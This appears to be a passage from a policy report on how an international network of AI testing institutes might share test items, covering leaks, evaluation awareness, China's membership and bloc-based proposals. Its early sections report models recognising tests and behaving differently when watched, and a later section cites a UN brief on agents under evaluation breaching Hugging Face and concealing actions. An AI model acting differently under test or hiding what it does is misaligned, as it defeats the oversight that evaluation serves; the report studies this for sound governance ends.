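Validation requires several teams to hold the test items, which increases the risk of a leak. If the items reach the internet, developers may collect them with the rest of their training data. Some test makers add a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that helps reveal whether a model has trained on the file, though it does not undo the contamination.

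The Canadian institute recommends keeping some test items private. If a model does much better on the published items than on the private ones, it has probably seen the published ones. But keeping a small number private gives limited protection, because a developer can generate thousands of similar items from the published ones and train on those. ISED's post concludes that only withholding a large proportion will substantially reduce the risk, and that evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold. One practical answer is to validate tests with fewer teams. The pilot needed three teams to hold the private items, and the other members could have used its results without seeing them.

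Models can also recognise a test they have never seen, so a model might behave well while being tested and differently afterwards. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes how Neo Research, a testing company in Singapore, studied models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Within a few months, these models went from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American models. One of the American models, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, had a recognition rate close to 80%. The figures come from one well-known kind of test, in which a fictional scenario threatens the model's goals or continued operation, so they may not hold for an ordinary set of questions.

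In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) offer a more general way to measure the problem. Their software estimates how well a model recognises tests and how recognisable a particular test is. A network could take the second measurement before adopting a test and again after distributing it, to see whether wider circulation had made the test easier to recognise.

It is still unclear how much a model's recognition that it is being tested distorts the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to know it was being tested. It also cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are in a test. A model that says nothing may still have recognised the test, according to the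 Network's guidance.

Leaks probably make recognition easier, because a model trained on old tests can learn what tests look like. But none of these studies measures that effect, and Neo Research attributes the rise among Chinese models to their general improvement. In the joint exercise, some agents noticed that the simulated tools were crude, which is another way to recognise a test. Keeping items secret therefore protects well against memorisation but less well against recognition.

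A more direct remedy is to adjust the model's internal activity during the test. Hua and colleagues, whose work the same paper cites, trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used this method to make it behave as it would with real users. Any institute with enough computing power could try this on an open-weight model. For a closed model, the institute would need the developer to give it access to the model's internals, and few developers are likely to grant that to a large network.

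## The case for opening the network to all governments

Supporters of an open network make five claims: dangerous models can come from any country, a bloc cannot test a model it cannot obtain, states give weight only to results they helped produce, exclusion drives states to rival bodies, and countries without testing institutes need trusted results most. Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others, and they support different designs. Some are reasons to admit China in particular, while others are reasons to serve small countries that may not want to join.

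### Who asks for openness, and in what words

*Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024), a China Daily article by two Chinese academics, made this argument about the Network by name shortly before its first meeting. It notes that China was missing from the Seoul signatories and concludes that China "must not be excluded" from establishing global AI norms. But the article does not call for China to join the Network. It says China stays away partly by choice, to keep its distance from "Global West-centric efforts", and cites the Shanghai Declaration, which came out of a Chinese conference in July 2024 and supports the UN as the main platform for AI governance. If Beijing still prefers the UN, China might not accept an invitation from the Network.

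Chinese officials talk more about access and help than about testing. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping promised to help other countries develop AI, promote Chinese open-source models and build institutions for global governance (Tan, 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*). When the UN General Assembly appointed its scientific panel in February, China urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" (Digital Watch, *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). Chinese membership also has support in the United States, where OpenAI suggested in May 2026 that China could join.

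The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, makes the general case for universality on the page for the UN panel's *Preliminary Report*, where he praises "independent science, drawn from every region, and available to every government". He was describing an assessment of existing research, so his words apply to shared tests only by extension.

The broadest group of governments to take up the subject did so on 21 September 2026. The text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries the names of leaders and ministers from 20 countries and of the president of the European Commission. A day later the count was 21 countries, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories made three requests:

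1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region can draw on scientific expertise, resources and evaluations it can trust.
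3. Members of the UN should consider founding an international institution, based on mechanisms that already exist, to set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

Six AI powers had not signed when Stanciuc counted: the United States, China, France, Japan, India and Britain, which coordinates the Network. Half of the Network's members were on the Finnish list: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU (through the Commission). Most of the signatories would use evaluations, while the United States and China, whose developers build the strongest models, stayed out.

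The statement is weaker support for an open testing network than it first appears. The second request is for access to evaluation, which a country can have without membership. The third is for a universal institution, but one that sets standards and enables verification. The leaders neither asked the Network to admit China nor suggested that every government should receive test items.

### Dangerous models can come from any country

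The claim that the next dangerous model could come from any country is exaggerated. The United States and China have most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so such a model is far more likely to come from one of them than from a country such as Peru. The claim is therefore a good reason to include China in a network, but not to include every government.

Chinese developers trail the leaders by months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned on 27 November that the gap may reach nine months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Nine months is the upper end of a forecast, so today's gap may well be smaller. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also reported that month that the US government and American laboratories were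 moving against methods Chinese companies had long relied on. In October, however, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were finding workarounds to the chip controls and narrowing the gap.

A lag of this size postpones a danger without removing it. If an American laboratory finishes a model in January that can break into company networks, then with a nine-month lag, a comparable Chinese model would arrive in October. The delay gives a bloc's institutes time to develop a test on the American model before the Chinese one arrives. But they would still have to run the test on the Chinese model, because its developer will have trained it differently and given it different safeguards.

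Tan reports that Chinese officials worry about Anthropic's Mythos, an American model with strong hacking abilities, because someone could use it to find weaknesses in software and exploit them against China. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), to the summer's best-known accident, in which AI agents under evaluation at the American company OpenAI breached Hugging Face. The panel warned that a local failure could spread across national boundaries. A Chinese testing office therefore has much the same reason to want results on American models as a British one has to want results on Chinese models. The two sides could trade results, which is probably a firmer basis for cooperation than goodwill.

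### A bloc cannot test a model it cannot obtain

A bloc can now test many Chinese models without asking anyone, because their developers publish the trained parameters, but they may not continue to do so. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese regulators had met large technology companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Tan notes that the talks covered both open-weight and proprietary models, and according to AsiaOne they included unreleased ones. On 1 October, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were "unlikely to remain freely downloadable".

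Two weeks later the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne, the draft would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps and application programming interfaces (APIs, which let a customer's software send questions to a model on the developer's servers). Exports of open-source technology would go through a simplified licence, and anything already public would be exempt. The consultation closed on 15 November, and in the meantime exporters must register certain transfers.

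These rules would not close off China's AI entirely. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads them as a signal that Beijing can stop the outflow but has chosen not to yet. Z.ai, one of the companies in the July talks, released the parameters of its GLM-5.3 publicly around the time the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

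The draft's choice of technologies should worry evaluators more than its overall scope. EconoTimes reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. These are the abilities foreign institutes most want to measure, so the models that most need testing could be the first to disappear from download sites. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, a reason many safety researchers would accept.

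The effect on testing depends on how much access remains.

| Foreign access to the model | What an outside institute can do | What it needs from China |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the parameters | Run any test on its own machines, tune the model and study its internal activity | Nothing |
| Online access only | Put questions to the model through the developer's filters, while the developer can see the questions | An account that the developer tolerates |
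| No foreign access | Nothing directly | A Chinese office that runs the test or lets others in |

If Chinese models can be downloaded, institutes elsewhere can test them without Chinese participation, though a Chinese team would add another independent run and fluent speakers of Mandarin. If the models were available only online, the institutes could still test the product, but less thoroughly. The developer could change the model between runs or block the tester's account, and an outsider might not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. If foreigners had no access at all, no new model could be tested unless someone in China agreed to it, so Chinese participation would be necessary. The institutes could keep studying the models they had already downloaded, but those would soon be out of date.

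#### Leaks

The usual objection to admitting China is that a Chinese member might leak or misuse test items. The objection is sound as long as Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, since other members can then test the models without sharing the items. It would be weaker if developers stopped publishing them. To test a model that never leaves China, foreign institutes would have to send their items there or accept scores from a Chinese team. Online access poses a milder form of this problem because every question passes through the developer's servers. Excluding China would therefore protect the items only if the network also gave up testing these closed models. A reasonable compromise is to use items the network is willing to expose for tests in China, and to keep the rest for models that members can run themselves.

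#### China's promises and its restrictions

Critics can fairly say that China's controls contradict its calls for openness. Xi made his pledges ten days after the report that regulators were considering restrictions. Tan adds that on 1 July Beijing gave itself broad powers to unwind completed deals and block transfers of sensitive technology.

Chinese commentators see no contradiction between export controls and openness. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) cites analysts who said the new list would not impede technological exchange, since companies could still export restricted technologies if they complied with the rules. *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (China Daily, 2026) cites officials and experts who paired the protection of core technologies with "high-level openness". This defence works better for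 customers than for inspectors, because access to a Chinese model through a website does not give a foreigner the right to examine how it works.

The United States has also restricted access to its models, despite being a founding member of the Network. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. It later eased the limits on Fable, but in July Mythos was still available only to selected American organisations, according to Tan. Membership alone doesn't oblige a government to let others see its models. An open network would therefore need to make access a condition of membership, for instance by requiring each member with frontier developers to make a named model available for testing by a set date. Founders could then judge China by whether it met the same condition they had to meet.

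### Results carry weight only with states that helped produce them

A government with competent testers can rerun a published test on a downloadable model and rely on its own result, whoever wrote the test. Participation matters more when a government can't rerun the test because the questions are secret or the model is closed. It must then rely on someone else's result, and it is unlikely to trust one from a rival.

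Political acceptance is separate from technical trust. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues that governments grant legitimacy to institutions that seem responsive to their priorities and representative of different national conditions. But too much government involvement damages scientific credibility.

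Taking part doesn't guarantee acceptance either. Two of the UN panel's 40 experts come from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The US government still voted against appointing the panel and called it an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", Digital Watch reports. The vote was 117 to 2, with Paraguay also opposed. This is an imperfect test, because the experts serve in a personal capacity and the US government has no part in their work. But it suggests that an open network could not count on a government's support merely because some of its nationals were involved.

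#### Vetoes and slow consensus

If governments must approve results before those results count, they can also delay or weaken them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual cautionary example. Governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line, according to *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), and Oweke puts its assessment cycle at six to seven years. The equivalent body for biodiversity takes three. A test result that arrived three years late would describe a model that hardly anyone still used.

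The UN's AI panel has been much faster than the IPCC, with an equally broad base. Its members' terms began on 12 February 2026, and they released a report on 1 July, days before the Global Dialogue, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Their brief on the Hugging Face breach followed in September, only months after the event. Some of this speed comes from the panel's lighter task, which is to review existing research annually. But most of the difference is probably because the panel's founders did not require government approval.

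An open network could let the institutes that ran a test publish the results, with other members free to dissent but unable to block publication. The existing Network has already worked without full participation, since nine members completed its two later joint exercises without the United States. The drawback is that a government that can't block a result can more easily disown it. Founders have to decide how much acceptance to give up for speed, and they should probably favor speed because models change every few months.

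Negotiating the rules also causes delay. Oweke recounts that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN panel and adopted a vague resolution instead, which left the experts to write their own procedures. A test-sharing network needs precise rules on who may see what. A small group could write the rules first and let other governments accept them later. The network would still be open in the sense used here, though governments that joined later would have less reason to see the rules as their own.

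### Whether a universal body can stay scientific

The UN's AI panel is the closest thing to a test of universal membership in AI science. Its experts come from countries as hostile to one another as Iran and Israel. Guterres promised "the first global, fully independent scientific body" on AI, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*. The panel tried to protect that independence by declining to recommend policy.

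Despite this restraint, the panel drew political criticism. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration* objects that the panel identified the concentration of computing power, data and talent in private hands but proposed no reforms to redistribute control over them. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the neutral language is itself political because the panel's definition of AI avoids mentioning the people who build it. These objections concern emphasis and framing, and they would apply to any expert body, including one with members from a single bloc.

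Tucker and colleagues' more serious doubt is that the panel has not shown how it secures its independence. It names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and it has published no declarations of its members' interests. Its report plays down disagreement with a note that no member endorses every point. The report also warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own models, yet it bases many of its claims about capabilities on evidence from developers. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture.

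Others worry about individual members. Four of the 40 hold their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, by contrast, had recommended experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Ukraine abstained in the appointment vote and raised a possible conflict of interest over the expert Russia had nominated.

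The panel's conduct since then is mildly encouraging. In its September brief, it was blunt about an incident at a leading American company, finding that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It also declined to predict a severe loss of control. The panel published the brief as world leaders gathered in New York, and its suggestion that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security comes close to policy advice. A finding that embarrassed China, or one of the three governments that fund the panel, would be a harder test.

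A universal body has so far done recognisable science for most of a year. Its experience is only partly applicable to the Network, because the panel's members are individuals, while the Network's seats belong to government offices. An open network would need to separate its member governments from the scientists who sign the results. Tucker and colleagues propose several measures that would help, including published methods for handling disagreement, a conflict-of-interest committee and pooled funding that ties no donor to a particular output. A testing network also has an advantage over the panel, because it can publish logs and code for many of its results so that doubters can check the scores themselves.

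Propaganda is harder to prevent. A government could put a domestic model through an easy test and then advertise the model as internationally approved. Any member could do this, and so could a company. The network's best defence is to publish each score with a list of what the test did not cover, and to forbid members to describe a result as an endorsement. Expelling a powerful state for breaking such a rule would be difficult, so the objection remains partly valid.

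### Exclusion drives states to rival bodies

The timing fits this claim. The Network first met in November 2024 without China, which proposed WAICO eight months later. But China had other reasons to found such a body. Tan describes an effort to win export markets for Chinese chips, cloud services and models, and to shape standards across the Global South. A seat in the Network would have served none of these aims. WAICO also does not test models, so it can hardly replace what China missed.

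States also do not divide neatly into camps. Kazakhstan has signed the WAICO agreement, the Pax Silica declaration and the September call for control of frontier models. Governments in its position seem to join any initiative open to them.

A narrower version of the claim is more convincing. States that have their own testers but are shut out of one testing network will look for partners elsewhere, and a Chinese research academy has been inviting them since July. Two networks might then report different scores for the same model, as the institutes in the Network's own pilot did at first, and nobody would have compared the protocols to find out why.

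Openness could also drive away the United States. It voted against a panel of independent experts and might well leave a testing network that admitted China. In the short run, losing the American institute would hurt the other members far more than gaining a Chinese office could help them.

### Countries without institutes need trusted results most

The Network has one African member and none from Latin America. Governments outside it are adopting models that they did not help build and often cannot test, including Chinese models that Beijing promotes abroad. Language differences make the problem worse, as the Network's multilingual exercise showed. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN panel has acknowledged how few of the world's roughly 7,000 languages developers optimise current models for.

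These countries need evaluation results, which they could use without joining the network. On 9 November 2026 six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) signed a declaration in Paris with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. They also saw a role for the Network in making methods and results accessible across regions. If they keep these promises, a ministry in Accra or Lima could look up a model before buying it. The ministry would not hold any secret test items, so its access would not add to the risk of leaks.

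Publication leaves two gaps. Sensitive findings, probably including many on cyberattacks and weapons, would stay private, although a government deciding whether to allow a model to be used in its power grid would want them. Governments that can only read the published results also have no say in which models or languages the institutes test next. A country with no laboratory can still help choose the tests and carry them out, because translating prompts and judging answers requires speakers of the language more than computing power.

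A small country's government choosing between an American model and a Chinese one may suspect each side's testers of favouring their own industry. A result that both American and Chinese institutes had reproduced would be more useful to it than a result from either alone, but no body that exists in 2026 can provide such a joint result.

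## The case for anchoring the network in one bloc

A score that American and Chinese testers had both reproduced would be valuable, but it would require the Americans to let Chinese testers handle some of the same material. Advocates of a bloc-anchored network think that is too risky. They argue that the most informative tests involve state secrets, that allies already have ways of sharing secrets, and that a rival could learn from the tests what to build. They also expect a small group to decide faster, and they want a bloc that controls the leading models to offer access as a reward for keeping its rules.

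These arguments favour different blocs. The argument from secrecy favours a handful of intelligence partners, probably fewer than the Network's ten members, while offering access as a reward works best in a large coalition that keeps admitting new states.

### Three circles, and China's place in them

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), an essay for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, makes the fullest case for a bloc. Philip Zelikow is a historian and former American diplomat, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their coauthors included Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, and Jason Matheny, who headed the RAND Corporation. They wanted governments to find out what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced models, including models that hostile states build for themselves. They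 gave this job to a coalition of allies because it is closer to military intelligence than to checking a company's product.

The essay describes two wider groups around this coalition. A short summary of it, the Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, describes the three groups as the core participants in coalition defence, the AI producers, and the wider community worried about the risks.

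The smallest circle would start with the British and American AI safety institutes, which were already testing unreleased models together in 2024. Its members would evaluate the worst threats and develop countermeasures. Other allies could join only after a political decision about each one, and China would be excluded.

The middle circle consists of a group of states that supply chips and other computing infrastructure, and a wider community of AI safety institutes that would discuss common problems and spread guidance and testing protocols. Zelikow and colleagues compare the group of states to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear help to countries that gave up military uses. In the AI version, the leading producers would share the benefits of safe systems with states that agreed to regulate their own AI, and might use export controls to enforce the bargain.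 Zelikow and colleagues call this worth considering but take no position on it.

The widest circle shares scientific knowledge. Its main product in 2024 was the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. Thirty countries took part, including China. Zelikow and colleagues wanted to keep China involved wherever the report's secretariat ended up.

| Circle | Who belongs | What members share | China |
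|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition defence | Britain and the United States, then selected allies | Classified threat evaluations and countermeasures | Excluded |
| Suppliers' group | States that control chips and computing infrastructure | Possibly the benefits of safe AI, in return for safeguards | Welcome if it creates an AI safety institute |
| Wider community of institutes | AI safety institutes, including those in the defence circle | Guidance, protocols and discussion of common safety issues | Probably welcome on the same condition |
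| Scientific assessment | Thirty countries in 2024 | A report on the state of the science | Already taking part |

It is unclear what China is being invited to join. The passage is about AI safety institutes, but it says that China "should be welcome to join a broader suppliers' group". A group that enforced its rules by withholding chips would be an odd one for the main target of American chip controls to join. The surrounding argument makes more sense if China could also attend the institutes' wider meetings. Zelikow and colleagues suggest that doing the sensitive work in a separate defence circle might avoid the dispute over including China. They point out that allies already discuss nuclear defence among themselves while belonging to the larger Nuclear Suppliers Group.

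The Network's joint tests and best-practice guidance belong in the middle circle. So the fullest case for a bloc supports keeping China out of the most sensitive testing, but probably allows a Chinese institute to join something much like the Network. Excluding China altogether would need a further argument. One possible argument is that the circles would not stay separate, since British and American testers would work in both. They would know from their classified work which abilities were the most worrying, and their questions in open meetings might reveal some of this.

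### Classified tests and the channels for sharing them

Zelikow and colleagues want evaluators to do more than examine finished products. A government might deliberately train an advanced model to cause harm, to see what an enemy could achieve and how to recognise an enemy doing it. They compare this to vaccine research, where scientists handle dangerous pathogens in high-security laboratories. The work may require intelligence reports, police information or data from government sensors, which companies don't have.

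Suppose a defence ministry wants to know whether a model could help disable a particular radar. It can't find out from a public benchmark, because the testers need to know the radar's real weaknesses. If the model succeeds, their report becomes secret too. No government would share the weaknesses or the report with a rival, and many would hesitate to share them with an ally.

The argument is sound for tests of this kind, but the Network has published no such tests. A government can refuse to share a radar test with China and still compare scores on a privacy test. The need for secrecy would justify excluding China completely only if nearly all useful tests were classified.

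Allies have channels for sharing secrets, including security clearances, protected communications and rules about passing information on. The best known belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But only four of the Network's ten members are in it. Restricting the Network to the Five Eyes would exclude Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, Kenya and the EU, and with them the institutes that ran most of the multilingual tests.

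Zelikow and colleagues warn against extending their defence circle to the Five Eyes as an "automatic reflex", because the alliance grew out of signals intelligence in the Second World War. They value it mainly as an example of how countries learn to trust one another. In their account, nuclear cooperation between allies was also unsteady. The Americans and British worked closely at first, fell out, and later repaired the relationship. The United States moved towards sharing more with allies under Eisenhower, then drew back under Kennedy. Zelikow and colleagues also expect American rules on arms exports to obstruct work with other countries. Existing channels could serve a small core soon, but a network of ten would probably need new agreements first.

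### What a rival could learn from the tests

Bucknall and colleagues warned that some tests and elicitation techniques could help a rival build the capabilities they measure. The testing that Zelikow and colleagues propose would add to this danger, because a team that trains a model to do harm and records which data and methods worked has written something close to a set of instructions. A bloc has good reason to keep those notes even from some of its own members. There is much less reason to withhold the translated prompts and scoring rules that the Network has exchanged so far.

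American officials have also accused Chinese companies of training their models on the answers of American ones, a practice known as distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies said six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had carried out "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

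In May, Anthropic had offered other explanations for how close Chinese laboratories were to the frontier. Its policy paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028 argued that democracies must lead in AI and currently have far more computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that the company partly blamed chip smuggling and the use of American computing power in foreign data centres. An analysis cited in the paper put Huawei's total computing capacity in 2026 at only 4% of Nvidia's. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones, but the account could still be correct.

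The distillation dispute is good evidence against giving Chinese testers access to unreleased American models, because anyone who can question a model at length can also collect its answers. It is weaker evidence against sharing tests, because a company copying a model needs the model's output and can get it without knowing how a government institute scores that output. Distillation may make testing more urgent, since a copy can acquire the original's abilities without all of its safeguards.

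### Whether a small group decides faster

Zelikow and colleagues think that universal bodies have a bad record of controlling dangerous technology. They find the records of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the World Health Organization discouraging, and the record of the nuclear non-proliferation agreements mixed. By their count, the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and did so only after their worst confrontation. The British and American AI safety institutes, by contrast, were testing unreleased models together about a year after their governments founded them.

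A joint test places no limit on anyone, however, so voluntary bodies are a fairer comparison than those treaties, which limited weapons. Among voluntary bodies, the advantage of an alliance is less obvious. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began its Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. Three years later, its work on AI had produced principles and codes of conduct but no enforceable regulation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. The Network's ten friendly members took about twenty months from their first meeting to publish their first best-practice document. The UN's scientific panel, which includes experts from rival countries, finished a report in less than five months.

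The number of governments that must approve a decision probably matters more than whether they are allies. Two institutes can agree on a test in a few weeks, which is a reason to let small groups of members start work without waiting for the rest. An open network could adopt this rule too.

### The 2026 proposals

In 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, asked democratic governments to organise as a bloc around the United States. Both wanted more than a test-sharing network, and their proposals differ in how they would treat China.

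#### The lunch in Évian

On 17 June the G7 leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives in Évian-les-Bains, France. The press could not attend, but Axios' *New global order* confirmed some of the remarks and quotes them. Hassabis called for "a U.S.-led standards body", ideally in close cooperation with "the international democratic community". Amodei told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter".

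Axios took that quotation as a call for democracies to unite against authoritarian governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) took it as a complaint that countries regulate AI in different ways, which would be inconvenient for any company that sells worldwide. Amodei may well have meant both.

The more specific claims about China come from people who spoke anonymously to CNBC, according to The Next Web. Two of them said that Amodei and Hassabis had proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules. One said that Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on structured access to frontier models and on a trade in chips that excluded China. That person and a third said that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had agreed that the United States could lead. Anthropic declined to comment, and Carney's office did not immediately respond. OpenAI's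 Chris Lehane said on the record that leaders from other countries had accepted that the United States could take the main role in setting standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum on testing. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

#### Amodei's coalition of democracies

The anonymous account of what Amodei said about chips is plausible, because he published much the same proposal that month. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. The democracies would also coordinate their safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits, defend one another, and reject the use of AI for repression. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies, then admit other states willing to meet its standards. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join.

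Testing is a small part of this plan. Regulators would learn from one another how to measure risks, and companies would face compatible requirements. Amodei's main concern is power, and he suggests in the essay that a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

Cuéllar and Matheny, two of the Hoover authors, commented on drafts of the essay, so the two proposals are not entirely independent, but their entry conditions are very different. Zelikow and colleagues would welcome China if it set up an institute, which any large government could do fairly quickly. To join Amodei's coalition, China would have to change how it governs. That may be a reasonable condition for sharing advanced chips, but in a network for comparing test scores it would exclude a competent tester for reasons unrelated to testing.

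Amodei gave China a more definite role in the autumn. The plan in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that someone can verify their safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
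3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

The plan's steps need not come strictly in order, so democracies could talk to Beijing before finishing their own arrangements. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the third step as American coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". It also welcomed the White House's move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

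The reason for caution is the fear of falling behind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's warning in the September essay that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party could run serious alignment risks or, if they avoided those, "militarily dominate democracies". Amodei therefore argues that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that democracies need strong defences but finds the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei does not specify which abilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long, and a country with the best model could still lack the factories to build drones.

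Evaluators can help answer Bauschard's questions. If they gave American and Chinese models the same tests of hacking or scientific ability, governments could discuss particular gaps instead of a general lead. This supports testing Chinese models widely, but it does not always justify admitting China to the network.

#### Hassabis's standards body

In July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* described an American body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private watchdog that polices Wall Street under government supervision. Industry would pay most of the costs. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not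 train for them, and it could coordinate a slowdown if the risks became serious enough. Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that independent members should hold a majority on the board and that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026.

Hassabis presents this as "a strong starting point" for international standards but does not explain how other governments would come to share control. He gives them no seats and does not mention China in the essay, but he says the rules could cover open or closed frontier models from any country. A Chinese company that wanted American customers would then have to let American testers examine its model, and the Chinese government would have no say in the tests.

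This is a clever way to reach Chinese models without Chinese membership, but it works only if the developer wants to sell in America. A company with few customers there could ignore the rule. If it published its model's parameters, people could download the model even if it hadn't passed.

The Brookings commentary recommends that the G7 accept the offer of a standards body, provided that governments and civil society take part alongside companies and that the standards are enforceable. Its best precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to write rules against money laundering. Countries that did not comply faced blacklisting in financial markets. A small group could set rules that outsiders had strong reasons to follow, because its members controlled something the outsiders needed.

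### Access as a reward

In AI, the bloc's equivalent of the financial markets is access to leading models and the chips that run them. If a member leaked test items or sold them to a developer, the others could cut off its early access to new models. Expulsion from a network that shares only paperwork would hurt much less. But the threat works only if access is hard to replace and states that follow the rules can count on getting it, and events in the summer of 2026 cast doubt on both conditions.

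#### The June restrictions

On 12 June, five days before the Évian lunch, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Next Web, it cited national security concerns over a reported jailbreak. The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic complied by disabling both models worldwide. Axios reports that the company and the government then negotiated for two and a half weeks without an established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid similar treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners.

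Allied governments had broken no rule, yet their citizens lost access along with everyone else's. Their visible response was to look for reassurance. Axios reported that heads of state at Évian repeatedly told Altman they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners. If the anonymous account is right, Carney accepted American leadership at the same lunch. The wish for reassurance may also have drawn some governments into Pax Silica.

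This could mean that allies trust the United States despite the episode, or that they had no better alternative. The second seems at least as likely, and if it is right, it is hard to predict how they would respond to another sudden cut-off. The Next Web notes that France and the EU have developed AI rules that do not depend on American leadership.

A similar order could cut off a British or Japanese team's access to an American model halfway through testing. Founders of a bloc could ask Washington to agree in advance to exempt partner institutes from restrictions on ordinary users. A refusal would show allies that their membership was worth little. Hassabis called the crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call" and concluded that Washington needed a more systematic process. Allies would also benefit from such a process if it covered them.

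#### Cheap Chinese models

Withholding American models is also a weaker deterrent when governments can download Chinese ones at little cost. A government that wants to translate documents or answer citizens' questions may hardly notice being a few months behind. It would care more if it wanted to find the weaknesses in its power grid before an attacker with a newer model did. The threat is therefore strongest in cybersecurity and other fields where the latest model makes a real difference.

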